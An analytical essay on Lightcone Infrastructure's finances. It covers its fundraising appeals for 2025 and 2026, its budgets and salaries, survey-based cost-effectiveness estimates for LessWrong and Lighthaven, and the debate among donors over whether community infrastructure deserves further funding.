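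The deduction also explains an odd number in Lightcone's appeal for 2026. Lightcone had applied to the fund for a 25% match, an extra 25 cents for each dollar it raised, up to $2.6 million in donations. Tallinn's deduction halved the match:

25% × $2,600,000 = $650,000

$650,000 / 2 = $325,000

$325,000 / $2,600,000 = 12.5%

Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure*, an automated check of the fund's published table, lists $661,000 for Lightcone in 2025 and another $650,000, marked separately. The second figure equals the full match, so it is probably that match. If so, Lightcone would receive at most about $656,000 of the combined $1.31 million, and the other half would count towards the $1.29 million that Tallinn is withholding. Habryka expected the deduction to be nearly complete if the appeal reached its target.

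In 2024 he had estimated that Lightcone was left with one sixth of its earlier institutional funding. Two of its three main funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy, had gone, and half of the remaining third was going to Tallinn. The estimate treats the three funders as equal, which he called "extremely rough".

Few other institutions could replace these funders. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund that Habryka helps manage, made a grant in 2025. But it was about to get new leaders, and Habryka expected them to worry more about being associated with Lightcone. Newer programmes, such as the British research agency ARIA's, pay for AI safety research but not for forums or venues.

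### The first public appeal

Lightcone had begun to depend on individuals in 2023, when its spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each that year. Smaller gifts included $100,000 from Scott Alexander and $50,000 from Patrick LaVictoire. Habryka gave about $300,000 of his own, mostly from cryptocurrency that had risen in value.

In late 2024, with about $200,000 in the bank, the team asked the public for $3 million. The first million would cover the interest postponed from the previous year and keep Lightcone running until May 2025. The second would last until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of the year. A user called drethelin opened the campaign with $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden at Lighthaven after him. It had promised a bench plaque to anyone who gave $1,000, but so many donors wanted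 one that it ran short of benches and raised the price to $2,000.

The campaign raised a little over $2 million. The total for 2025 reached about $3.1 million, partly through mid-year grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Without these grants, Lightcone would have had to borrow against the property next to Lighthaven. Individual donors had kept the organisation open for several months, but it still needed institutional funding to get through the year.

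Some readers doubted that a forum's users could support an organisation of this size. One counted about 4,000 users a month, assumed that half couldn't or wouldn't pay, and calculated that the rest would each have to give $1,000 a year. Something Awful, an older forum, had charged its members a one-time fee of $10 to $25. Habryka replied that he had drawn the chart badly. About 10,000 people logged in each month, and around 230,000 visited. If half of those who logged in paid, raising $2 million a year would take $400 from each, which is still a lot for a website. Spread across all monthly visitors, it would be about $9 each, but most visitors never log in and would be hard to charge.

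The appeal therefore relied on a smaller number of people who thought they owed Lightcone something. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000. He had tried to pick an amount that would fund LessWrong reasonably well if all its users followed a similar policy. Another reader suggested paid subscriptions with perks such as coloured usernames. Habryka was interested but cautious, because he didn't want readers to feel that LessWrong was trying to sell them something.

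Donors also wanted more control over what they paid for. One valued the campus but thought LessWrong might do more harm than good, and wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. Another thought LessWrong was enormously valuable but feared that new features would spoil it. Open Philanthropy had been able to restrict its funding to LessWrong, whereas someone who gives $1,000 to the general appeal has to trust Habryka to divide it among Lightcone's projects.

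### The budget and the salaries

Lightcone planned to spend $4.45 million in 2025, not counting the postponed interest. The budget was $2.6 million for Lighthaven's upkeep and interest, $1.4 million for core staff, $330,000 for other software and accounting staff, and $120,000 for web hosting and software subscriptions. Habryka expected about 65% of the core team's work to go into LessWrong. That share of the core salaries plus the $120,000 comes to about $1 million, excluding the other staff's pay.

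After subtracting what Lighthaven expected to earn, Lightcone needed the sums in the second column from donors. The third column shows what it spent:

| Millions of dollars | Plan for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's deficit, including that year's interest | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| LessWrong and other work | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total from donors | 2.9 | 3.1 |

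Savings elsewhere offset less than half of the extra loss at Lighthaven. The total was only about $200,000 above the plan, which is fairly close for an organisation that took on several large projects at short notice.

The salaries attracted more criticism. Dividing $1.4 million among six people gives about $233,000 each. Pollock counted seven staff, calculated $200,000 each, and called this "Not bad for a non-profit." These figures overstate what the staff take home because they include payroll taxes and probably health insurance and other benefits. One commenter wrote that if they worked for an organisation in such trouble, they would ask for their pay to be cut by at least half.

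Habryka answered that Lightcone had already done this. For six to eight months its salaries had been about half the usual level on average, and he had given up his own. He normally pays people about 70% of what he is confident they could earn in industry. Half of that is 35%, so someone who left could expect to earn nearly three times as much. He thought he would lose staff if this continued. Over most of his time at Lightcone he had earned around $70,000 a year on average, among the lowest salaries there, partly to show staff and donors that he wasn't doing the work for the money.

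By the end of 2025 salaries hadn't risen for quite a while and had fallen below the level set by the 70% rule. How generous the rule is depends on which jobs it uses for comparison. According to one reader, OpenAI pays senior technical staff about $900,000 a year in cash and shares. Lightcone's average cost per person is about a quarter of that, so Habryka was presumably thinking of employers that pay less.

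### The appeal for 2026

Lightcone published its next appeal when it had less than a month's money in the bank. Longterm Wiki dates the appeal to 13 December 2025. Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million so that it could also build a reserve. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven, though he promised to find a good home for LessWrong's archive.

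Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed a total of $1,457,155 on 7 June 2026. Two months later the total was only $1,200 higher, so the campaign had effectively ended. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a final figure. The page may leave out some gifts of shares and cryptocurrency, donations through partner charities in Europe, and the 12.5% match. If only the match is missing, it would add about $182,000 and bring the total to $1.64 million, around $360,000 short of the target.

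This was enough to avoid closure but left little to spare. When the appeal opened, Habryka expected Lighthaven to earn at most $200,000 more in 2026 than in 2025. If its costs didn't rise, the campus would need about $200,000 from donors. Everything else would take another $1.7 million, leaving Lightcone about $260,000 short of the $1.9 million it needed. The campus's forecast had improved a little by June, which would narrow the gap. An ordinary grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund or a loan against the property next door could cover the rest. Lightcone doesn't appear to have said whether it took out the loan.

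One donor commented on the page, praising Lightcone's honesty and saying they would rather support something that "honestly disagrees with me" than something that panders. Moskovitz had left partly because he didn't want to pay for opinions he disliked. Donors like this one are less likely to leave for that reason, but they have far less money.

### The end of 2026

Lightcone doesn't seem to have launched an appeal for 2027. This may mean little, since the last one began in mid-December. Or Lightcone may have found other money, though it hasn't announced any large new donor.

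Many people hoped that Anthropic's employees would be those donors. When Habryka published the 2026 appeal, one reader asked how likely it was that a few of them would soon cover most of Lightcone's needs, and thought it would be sad to let Lightcone die "just before the cavalry arrives". The reader suggested that if no such help was coming, people should consider starting a different AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund. In July 2026, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz was still saying that money from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI would arrive soon.

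Lightcone built Lightcone Commons partly to help these new donors decide where to give. By mid-November the team had announced the first round's grants on the platform's home page, *The commons without the tragedy*. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic employees have given much to Lightcone itself. Habryka had kept Lightcone from applying to Lightspeed Grants. If he follows the same rule with the Commons, Lightcone can earn its 3% fee on the new donors' grants, but those donors would have to support LessWrong separately.

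## Estimates of what the money buys

Few of the individual donors who now keep Lightcone running can investigate it themselves. Habryka has given them several estimates of how much good it does per dollar. He called these "terrible quantitative estimates" that would miss 95% of the complexity, but found them useful as rough checks. Two of the estimates use surveys that Open Philanthropy ran for its own purposes, so Lightcone had no control over the answers.

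### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who worked or hoped to work on the long-term future what had helped them get there. Its staff and advisers invited 242 people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Of these, 217 filled in a questionnaire that took about three hours, and each was paid $200.

One part of the survey listed 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places, and asked how each had affected the respondent's "positive impact". Open Philanthropy gave an item 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and the same numbers with a minus sign if it had hindered. It weighted each score by its advisers' best guess at how much good the respondent's career would do. The sum of an organisation's weighted scores is its net weighted impact points.

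Suppose an organisation spent $9,000 and three respondents rated it. Ana, with a weight of 20, says it helped her a lot, which is worth 200 points. Ben, with a weight of 10, says it helped him (30 points). Chloe, with a weight of 50, says it slightly hindered her (−50 points). The total is 180 points, so each point cost $50.

Lightcone Infrastructure published these costs in its appeal for 2025:

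| Organisation | Dollars per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 9 |
| LessWrong since the relaunch | 46 |
| 80,000 Hours | 88 |
| CEA with the EA Forum | 223 |
| CFAR | 273 |

A dollar spent on LessWrong bought nearly twice as many points as one spent on 80,000 Hours, and about five times as many as one spent on CEA. SPARC received even more points per dollar, but volunteers do most of its work and the calculation treats their time as free.

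The table leaves out parts of the field, so second place in it doesn't mean second place overall. Open Philanthropy chose the organisations partly by whose budgets were easy to obtain, and Habryka left out one that had ranked below LessWrong, at that organisation's request. University groups and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were among the most helpful items in the survey, but the table has no costs for them. In the survey's report, LessWrong, old and new combined, is in the second tier. It scored near the top by some measures and much lower by others.

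The choice of measure matters because people answer differently when they see a list of names. Open Philanthropy's own programmes came first or second when respondents rated the items on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. The points come from the list ratings. Respondents may have rated organisations by whether they liked them, which is easier to judge than whether the organisations had helped them.

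The totals are also sensitive to a few people's weights, because Open Philanthropy gave most respondents weights below 100 and a few much larger ones. It called the weights guesses and said it would already give some people quite different ones. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of several of those organisations, including CFAR, commented on the survey's design.

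The results are also old. Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the effects people reported happened between 2015 and 2018. The new LessWrong opened in September 2017, so the survey mostly missed its later years. The site's team was tiny then and had started with $90,000, but by late 2024 LessWrong cost more than $1 million a year. The $46 figure is therefore good evidence that reviving the site was cheap for what it achieved, but weak evidence of what a dollar given today would achieve.

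### The count of 2023

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with about 350 people. It again showed respondents a list of influences and asked for their top four. Habryka had no cost figures this time, so he divided each organisation's number of mentions by his own estimate of its budget from 2020 to early 2023.

He seems to have used different periods for different organisations. Lightcone and LessWrong had 55 mentions between them, and he reported 6.8 mentions per million dollars, which implies spending of about $8.1 million. At his estimate of $2.3 million a year, that is three and a half years of spending. The same calculation gives about 3.6 years for university groups but only 3.25 for 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism conferences. The last column below uses 3.25 years for all of them:

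| Project | Mentions | Estimated yearly budget | Habryka's mentions per $1 million | With one period for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone and LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| EA conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%. Any shared period would give the same order, because changing the period divides every row by the same amount.

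A 15% lead is small compared with the uncertainty in the numbers. Of Lightcone's 55 mentions, 40 were for LessWrong and 15 for its other work, and one respondent could choose both. If all 15 people who named the other work had also named LessWrong, only 40 people would have credited the organisation, or 5.4 per million dollars, which is behind both 80,000 Hours and the university groups.

The budgets are less certain than the counts. Lightcone would lose its lead over 80,000 Hours if it had spent an average of $2.65 million a year instead of $2.3 million. Habryka's figure reasonably leaves out the construction of Lighthaven, which hadn't opened and so couldn't have helped anyone. But Lightcone says it was spending about $8 million a year in 2022, more than the $7.5 million he estimates for the whole period. For his estimate to hold, construction would have to explain most of the difference.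 The budget for university groups is a guess based on a few grants, and they would come first if they had spent under $3.8 million a year.

Habryka left out the 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing because he couldn't assign it a budget. This weakened his case for Lightcone, since many people read that writing on LessWrong. The corrected table supports his conclusion that, by this narrow method, Lightcone was "competitive with the best interventions" but the case for calling it the very best was unstable.

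### What the surveys miss

Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey, thought Habryka's method broadly made sense but stressed how rough it was. A programme can look very cheap because it happened to help two or three excellent people, but he thought LessWrong had reached enough people to make that unlikely.

He was more worried about harm. Open Philanthropy had invited people because their careers were going well, so the survey mostly collected success stories. Someone who read LessWrong at 19, disliked it and gave up on AI safety would not have been invited. Open Philanthropy also asked about hindrances, which reduced the points for almost every item by less than a tenth, but Rose doubted that such questions reveal much of the harm.

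If LessWrong had driven away enough promising people to cancel half its points, each remaining point would have cost $92, slightly more than at 80,000 Hours. Other organisations drive people away too, so the ranking might not change. But even these successful respondents tended to react more negatively to items associated with the rationalists than to other items. Leaving out the people who were driven away therefore probably overstates LessWrong's cost-effectiveness more than that of 80,000 Hours.

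Rose also pointed out that someone could accept that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better somewhere else. The surveys can't show whether that is true, because nobody can report how their career would have gone with a different forum. The surveys also describe past spending, and Rose expected additional funding for LessWrong to achieve less than earlier funding.

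### Lighthaven's pricing rule

Lighthaven's customers pay to use it, which makes their opinion of it more informative than a rating. In 2024, Lightcone asked many organisations it already knew for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next-best venue. It then estimated the extra cost of hosting each event and charged the midpoint between the two figures.

Suppose a conference would pay up to $40,000 for a venue, and hosting it costs Lightcone an extra $20,000. If the price is $30,000, Lightcone gains $10,000 towards its fixed costs, and the conference gets a venue worth $10,000 more to it than it paid. The surplus is the $20,000 difference between the venue's value to the conference and the marginal cost of hosting it.

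If V is the most the organiser would pay, C the marginal cost and P the price, then

P = (V + C) / 2

Organisers on average put V at about twice C. Replacing V with 2C gives P = 1.5C, and so

V / P = 2C / 1.5C = 1.33

Customers therefore received about $1.33 of value for each dollar they paid. In his appeal for 2026, Habryka expected Lighthaven's 2025 revenue to reach about $3.1 million, which would make the value about $4.1 million. The campus cost $3.6 million that year, including interest, so by this rule it was worth about $500,000 more than it cost.

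The same rule gives a worse result for 2024, when the campus earned about $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million. Its value to customers would have been $2.4 million, $200,000 less than the cost. In his Manifund proposal that year, Habryka put the campus at about 45% of capacity, and it had been closed for part of the year, so 2024 may be an unfair test. But the 2025 result depended on full weekends and on MATS, which has since left.

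The estimate also depends on the factor of two, which Lightcone derived from organisations it already had relationships with but applied to every customer. These organisations had a reason to give low figures. If the conference in the example had claimed that its limit was $30,000, it would have paid $25,000 instead of $30,000. Many organisers also raised their estimates after their events. Both suggest that these organisations valued the campus at more than twice its marginal cost. Other customers may value it at less, since their alternatives are ordinary hotels and Lightcone charges more to customers who can't easily go elsewhere. For 2025 the campus breaks even if customers as a whole valued their events at about 1.4 times the marginal cost, so the factor of two leaves some room for error.

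The campus's value to a donor also depends on what its customers do with the benefit. The rule measures value in the customers' own money, and Habryka says it shows the campus is worth funding "if you thought it was worth funding the organizations" that use it. At $3.1 million of revenue, customers gained about $1 million beyond what they paid, and the campus fell about $500,000 short of its costs. If more than half of that gain went to organisations the donor would have supported anyway, covering the shortfall did more for them than giving them the $500,000 directly. If most of it went to groups the donor doesn't care about, the money would have been better spent elsewhere. If it went to groups the donor thinks are harmful, such as an AI company hiring engineers, a larger gain is worse.

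Lightcone hasn't published how the surplus is divided among its customers. MATS was the largest customer in 2025 and paid a low daily rate, so it probably received much of the surplus. A donor who valued MATS could have been fairly confident about that year, but has less reason to be confident about the years since MATS moved out.

One reader suggested charging regular customers nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose the whole benefit if Lightcone went bankrupt. At those prices the campus would have had revenue of $4.1 million and a profit of $500,000. The higher prices would have transferred value from customers to Lightcone without creating more, but donors would no longer have had to ask whether the customers deserved the subsidy.

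### What the same attention would cost

For LessWrong and *AI 2027*, Habryka also estimated what it would cost to buy the same audience. In the appeal for 2025, he valued LessWrong's roughly 20 million yearly views at $2 each, the price of a click from an American reader, for a total of $40 million. He based a lower estimate on online video, where getting someone to watch a 30-second advertisement costs about 30 cents. He put the cost of the 12 million minutes that readers spent on LessWrong each year at $4 million, but at that price they would cost $7.2 million. He seems to have charged 30 cents per minute instead of per half-minute.

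If LessWrong carried advertisements, it would earn about $2 per 1,000 views, or $40,000 a year, which is a thousandth of the cost of buying the clicks. *AI 2027* would have earned about $20,000, while Habryka says its traffic would have cost $20 million to buy. His estimate also treats each of the 10 million page views as a separate click, although one click can lead to several page views. Using the 5 million users instead would halve the estimate.

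Neither price measures what a visit is worth to humanity. A company pays $2 for a click because some of the people who click will buy something. If one visitor in 50 buys a product that earns the company $100, each click is worth $2 to the company, whether or not the product is any good. The cost of buying something measures its value only if somebody would otherwise have bought it, and nobody was going to spend $20 million on advertisements for *AI 2027*.

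Habryka also compared LessWrong with social networks by multiplying its active users by what each network earns per American user. He thought LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the networks' standards. That comes to $66,000 to $660,000 a year at Reddit's $22 per user, or $680,000 to $6.8 million at Facebook's $227. These estimates span a hundredfold range that includes LessWrong's cost of a little over $1 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether the site is worth what it costs.

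### Think tanks and engagement hours

Habryka also compares *AI 2027* with the work of a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy gave CSET around $100 million. Habryka says he would trade everything it has published for the reach of *AI 2027*. He concedes that some of its work had real effects, including its studies of the computer chip supply chain, and that his comparison leaves out the careers it helped, such as that of Jason Matheny, who went on to lead the research organisation RAND.

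This is his preference, and a reader who thinks *AI 2027* misled people won't share it. It also compares one success with a budget that covers failures too. If a project like *AI 2027* costs $750,000 and has a one in 20 chance of attracting as much notice, funders would have to spend about $15 million for each success. That might still be cheap compared with CSET, but it is 20 times the cost of the successful project alone.

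A reader proposed asking how much political groups would pay for the vice president to read a document and speak well of it. That gets closer to the people whose decisions matter, but it has the same fault as the advertising price, because lobbyists for bad policies would pay for his attention too.

Habryka's last comparison is with 80,000 Hours, which has a budget of about $15 million a year and uses hours of engagement as the main measure in its own cost-effectiveness estimates. Its latest report listed 578,733 hours, while the *AI 2027* website had 745,423 by late 2025. Habryka argued that if 80,000 Hours was worth funding, *AI 2027* was worth at least $15 million. He gives Lightcone 30% of the credit, which would be $4.5 million, or two to three years of its budget. The AI Futures team would give Lightcone 15%, which would be $2.25 million, or roughly one year of its budget.

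Much of 80,000 Hours' own total came from a video it made about *AI 2027*. Habryka takes this as a sign that the charity values time spent on the scenario about as highly as time spent on its other material. But the charity's budget also pays for career coaching, which adds few hours to the total and may change more lives than a video does.

The costs per hour can be set beside the surveys:

| | Hours of engagement | Approximate cost | Cost per hour |
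|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 578,733 | $15 million | $26 |
| LessWrong | 200,000 | Over $1 million | At least $5 |
| *AI 2027* | 745,423 | $750,000 | $1 |

Measured by the hours people spend on each, LessWrong is up to five times as cost-effective as 80,000 Hours. Lightcone as a whole, including LessWrong, was only about 15% more cost-effective than 80,000 Hours when measured by mentions in the 2023 survey. The figures cover different years, but the difference between the two estimates is too large for that to explain all of it. An hour with 80,000 Hours probably did several times as much for the careers Open Philanthropy was asking about as an hour on LessWrong.

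The good done by a piece of writing depends on how many people read it, how much it changes each of them, and whether the change is for the better. Audience figures measure only the first. Habryka expects most of LessWrong's effect to come from a very small number of important decision-makers. If he is right, total visitor numbers are almost irrelevant, because one vice president among 5 million visitors makes no visible difference to the total. He also says that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced people at the top of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. That is strong evidence of reach, but it could also count against the site, given his fear that people with such ideas had helped to speed up AI. His estimates for *AI 2027* assume that its ideas improve the world.

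### Judges without ties to Lightcone

For the 2026 appeal, Habryka collected all the public evaluations of Lightcone he could find. Many came from people close to Lightcone. Mowshowitz ranked it first among the charities he considered, and Kokotajlo put it in his top tier.

Two other writers don't seem to have worked with Lightcone. One, who listed it among several ideas for spending $10 million, thought LessWrong had probably been cost-effective at bringing people into the movement, and that the value of Lighthaven depended more on what a donor thought of the Bay Area rationalists.

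The other illustrated the choice with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth 1 point on average, and Lightcone makes every one of them 20% better. Lightcone is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, twice as much as an average organisation but less than a well-chosen policy group worth 5. The result depends entirely on the 20% figure, for which nobody has any data. At 50%, Lightcone would be worth 5 points, the same as the policy group.

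Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators have no close ties to Lightcone, and their continued recommendations to fund it are a further check. But they don't publish estimates that outsiders could examine, and the fund's main donor is also Lightcone's lender.

That leaves Rose as probably the best-informed judge without a personal attachment. He wrote that he felt no debt to Lightcone or LessWrong and had never much shared their "vibes". He still thought readers who agreed with Lightcone's approach could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options. But he had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, so judging it harshly would also have meant criticizing his own team's decisions.

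## Arguments for and against funding community infrastructure

Habryka tells donors that giving to Lightcone is very likely the best way to use their money to improve humanity's future. Samin advises anyone who wants to do the most good to give elsewhere. Several others admire Lightcone's past work but aren't sure it should get additional donations.

### The case for giving

Community infrastructure can improve many projects at once. Mowshowitz calls Lightcone a "large force multiplier" and thinks it could use more than ten times the roughly $3 million a year it needs and still get excellent returns. Kokotajlo says that as a philosophy student he wrote academic papers on the future of AI, which took about ten times as long to write as LessWrong posts. The papers took years to be published and years more to get replies from strangers, while his LessWrong posts got comments quickly. Donors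 to the forum fund this faster feedback without having to guess which students will use it well.

Supporters also say that Lightcone would be hard to replace. This is more plausible for LessWrong, which has an archive of about 100,000 posts and habitual readers, than for Lighthaven. Other venues could serve the campus's customers, though with a real loss. Lighthaven's own pricing rule implies that the average customer would lose a benefit worth about a third of what it now pays if it had to move to the next-best venue.

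The third argument concerns other funders. According to Lightcone Commons, investors want to be first into a good company because early money buys more shares, while donors want to be last because, if someone else pays for a charity, they have more left for causes that nobody else supports. Good projects can therefore go underfunded while funders wait for one another. Habryka adds that his biggest funders left for reasons other than the quality of the work. If he is right, a private gift should do more good at Lightcone than at a charity that large foundations already fund generously.

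He also thinks that people who have benefited from Lightcone's work should give something back, and several donors agree. One gave $5,000, reasoning that LessWrong deserved some credit for their move from academic mathematics to AI safety, and so for part of their salary. Greenblatt asked people to read his $3,000 donation only as a sign that Lightcone was a pretty good place to donate and that its users had reasons to cooperate in paying for it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called Lightcone a rare case where supporting an effective charity also means supporting one's local community.

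Part of such a debt is owed to groups other than Lightcone. Kokotajlo first heard about the dangers of AI on the old LessWrong, which MIRI maintained, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of what came later. A debt for past work also doesn't show what another dollar would do. Samin once gave to Lightcone as a thank-you, using money he sets aside for gifts that feel good rather than the money he uses to improve the world.

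### What the next dollar does

Rose's main reservation was about marginal value. LessWrong's users write most of its content, so he thought it plausible that a larger staff would add little. He guessed that LessWrong's returns fall more steeply than those of many other grantees, "perhaps by something like 3x-10x", and called this a very made-up number.

Suppose each extra $100,000 makes the next dollar 3% less valuable at an ordinary charity and 9% to 30% less valuable at LessWrong. After $500,000 of extra funding, the next dollar at the ordinary charity would keep 86% of its original value (0.97⁵). At LessWrong it would keep 62% at the 9% rate and 17% at the 30% rate. If LessWrong started out twice as good per dollar, it would still be ahead at the 9% rate (1.25 against 0.86) but far behind at the 30% rate (0.34 against 0.86).

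Rose doubted some of the items on Lightcone's wish list, but he knew that the staff were taking large pay cuts, and he thought careful interface design could improve online discussion. His guess was only about LessWrong, and he had no strong view on Lighthaven.

Lightcone responds that the next dollars it receives will determine whether it survives. Habryka described the payoff as "quite spiky". During the appeal for 2025, a reader argued that LessWrong lacked excellent posts, which better web design wouldn't fix. Habryka replied that most visits go to posts more than a year old, so the design determines what people find. He added that short informal posts took off only in 2023, when developers, largely the EA Forum's, worked out how prominent to make them. The reader was only slightly persuaded but gave $5,000, mainly because Habryka had pointed out that Lightcone might miss its first goal.

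To illustrate the threshold argument, suppose a donor is considering giving $10,000 to the 2026 appeal and thinks that, without her gift, the total is equally likely to land anywhere between $1 million and $2 million. Her gift saves Lightcone only if the total would otherwise have fallen less than $10,000 short of the $1.4 million it needed, which has a 1% chance of happening. If a year of Lightcone is worth $3 million of ordinary grants, the expected value of her gift is $30,000 of ordinary grants. If she knows that others have already given $1.5 million, the value of her gift depends on Rose's falling curve instead of the threshold.

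The $3 million in this example should count only the value Lightcone provides beyond whatever would replace it. One donor expected the online community to survive in a diminished form, perhaps on the blogging platform Substack. If a successor recovered two thirds of the value, the gift would be worth only the amount donated.

The funding threshold was real in 2026, when the last public total was a little under $60,000 above the minimum, or perhaps $240,000 above it with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's match. But Lightcone can make the threshold argument every year that it starts with an empty bank account, and it partly sets the threshold itself, since Habryka has said he wouldn't want to run LessWrong on a much smaller budget.

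Donors disagree about the value of giving more once Lightcone's immediate funding needs are met. Greenblatt, who usually makes larger gifts to fewer charities, thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone wanted for 2025 was probably worse than some of his other options. Another donor called LessWrong a clear success but was unsure how much good additional money would do, then became more hopeful after comparing the site with its earlier versions.

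### Policy work as the rival

The donor who gave Lightcone 2 points for improving ten fields by 20% each, and a well-chosen policy group 5, did not account for what each option costs or how large the fields are. Suppose, for illustration, that the ten fields together spend $200 million a year and that Lightcone needs $2 million from donors. Improving all ten fields by 1% would then do as much good as another $2 million of average spending. To match a policy group that does five times as much good per dollar as average spending, Lightcone would have to improve the fields by 5%. A 20% improvement would be worth $40 million of average spending, four times what the policy group would achieve with the same $2 million.

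So a small improvement to everything can be the better investment if the total being improved is large and the improvement, which nobody has measured, is real. These figures are also averages, so Rose's point about the next dollar applies to them as much as to the surveys.

The same donor wrote that someone who was very unsure which work was best might reasonably choose Lightcone, because it spreads its benefits widely. He valued the policy group at 5 points and Lightcone at 2. If the policy group will either be worth 5 points or achieve nothing, Lightcone has the higher expected value when the policy group's chance of success is under 40%.

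Policy work can sometimes be valued more directly. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a letter from Balsa Research, a policy group he works with that wants to change the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. The letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who calculated that the grantmaker's usual standard would justify spending $1.7 million, nearly a year of Lightcone's donations, for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. Economists can estimate the cost of the Jones Act, but they have no similar figure for an AI treaty or a better argument on LessWrong, so the policy donor's 5 is as much a guess as Lightcone's 20%.

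Lightcone also does work beyond community infrastructure, such as helping publish *AI 2027*, which reached politicians. But a donor who wants more work of that kind can't be sure that a general gift will pay for it.

### Does LessWrong take writers from blogs?

One critic, whom Habryka quoted in the 2026 appeal, strongly endorsed giving to Lighthaven but not to LessWrong. He thought that much of the new writing on LessWrong would otherwise have appeared on new or established blogs, where more people would have seen it. He also believed that weighted votes and authors' power to moderate comments lead to groupthink, so that even a large net increase in writing would do harm. He thought the community should accept losing some posts by people who fear rude or ignorant replies.

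His argument about displacement depends on what share of LessWrong posts would otherwise have gone on blogs, and on how much good a post does there compared with on LessWrong. Suppose 60 of every 100 posts would have gone on blogs. If a post does the same good in either place, the site adds 40 posts' worth. If a post does one and a half times as much good on a blog, the blogs lose 90 posts' worth and the net gain is 10. Above about 1.67 times, the site does net harm.

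There is some evidence against him. Mowshowitz keeps a popular blog and his writing also appears on LessWrong, so an author can publish in both places. The Inkhaven residents seem to have put only about a sixth of their posts on LessWrong and the rest elsewhere, which suggests that Lightcone also supports writing on other blogs. And Kokotajlo's alternative to LessWrong was a philosophy journal. But these people all already had blogs, joined a blogging programme or wanted an academic audience. Nobody seems to have asked a random sample of LessWrong authors where they published before and where they would publish without LessWrong.

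Even that survey would miss part of the benefit that Salamon described in 2016. If people reply to one another better when they have read the same posts, moving 60 posts from 60 blogs to one site may be an improvement even if nobody writes anything new. The critic would answer that people who read and vote on the same things also come to think alike. Both effects are plausible, and both come from people reading the same posts.

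### An unhelpful messenger

Kokotajlo gave Lightcone $10,000 but also raised an objection to LessWrong. He would not be surprised if the fate of humanity depended mainly on whether powerful people take the risk of misaligned AI seriously when it matters, and if that depended mainly on whom they associate with the idea. They might listen to esteemed professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but dismiss "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". In that case, he wrote, the harm from that association might outweigh LessWrong's good effects, and it might have been better if the site had never existed.

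*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) dismisses the field because of its origins among the rationalists. It treats everyone else who works on AI safety as, in effect, "a smokescreen" for that group and concludes that they shouldn't make policy. Apart from its allegations about individuals, the essay makes the kind of argument Kokotajlo feared, since it would disqualify a professor who had never visited Berkeley.

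It is harder to tell how often this criticism persuades anyone. Gyges complains that Senator Bernie Sanders listens to Yudkowsky. In March 2026 Sanders posted a video of his conversations with people he called leading AI experts, including Yudkowsky, so at least one prominent politician was evidently not put off. Ideas can also spread without being associated with LessWrong. Matt Clifford, the chair of the British research agency ARIA, said that when he visited China before an AI summit, people grouped the risks they wanted to discuss much as a LessWrong or EA Forum post would. He didn't know how much of this came from those forums.

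Lightcone Commons complains that funders police their grantees' associations because they care more about good publicity than good results. This is a fair criticism of some funders, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo, who worries about the results of association. His worry also weakens the claim that Lightcone lost its funders for reasons unrelated to merit. If association with the rationalists makes politicians less willing to act, that is a drawback of the work, whatever Moskovitz's reasons were.

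Critics would have plenty of material without Lightcone, since Yudkowsky was a public figure before the relaunch and the old archive would stay online if Lightcone closed. Lightcone therefore adds to the reputational harm only through the new prominence it brings. Its best-known product, *AI 2027*, appeared under the name of Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on a site that doesn't look like a forum. Kokotajlo concluded that Lightcone's high standards of honesty made it a good bet, and that any harm would be a side effect.

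### Helping a movement that may do harm

If infrastructure amplifies all the work it supports, it also amplifies the harmful work. In the policy donor's example, suppose that eight of the ten fields do 1 point of good each and two do 3 points of harm each. The total is then 8 − 6 = 2 points instead of 10, and making all ten fields 20% more effective adds 0.4 points instead of 2. If the two harmful fields did 4 points of harm each, the same 20% increase would have no net benefit.

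Habryka took this possibility seriously enough to close the Lightcone Offices. In a message to the members, copied into *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Ben Pace wrote that the team wanted to "step back and renegotiate" its relationship with the movement it had been serving. A donor may ask why the same worry doesn't apply to LessWrong and Lighthaven.

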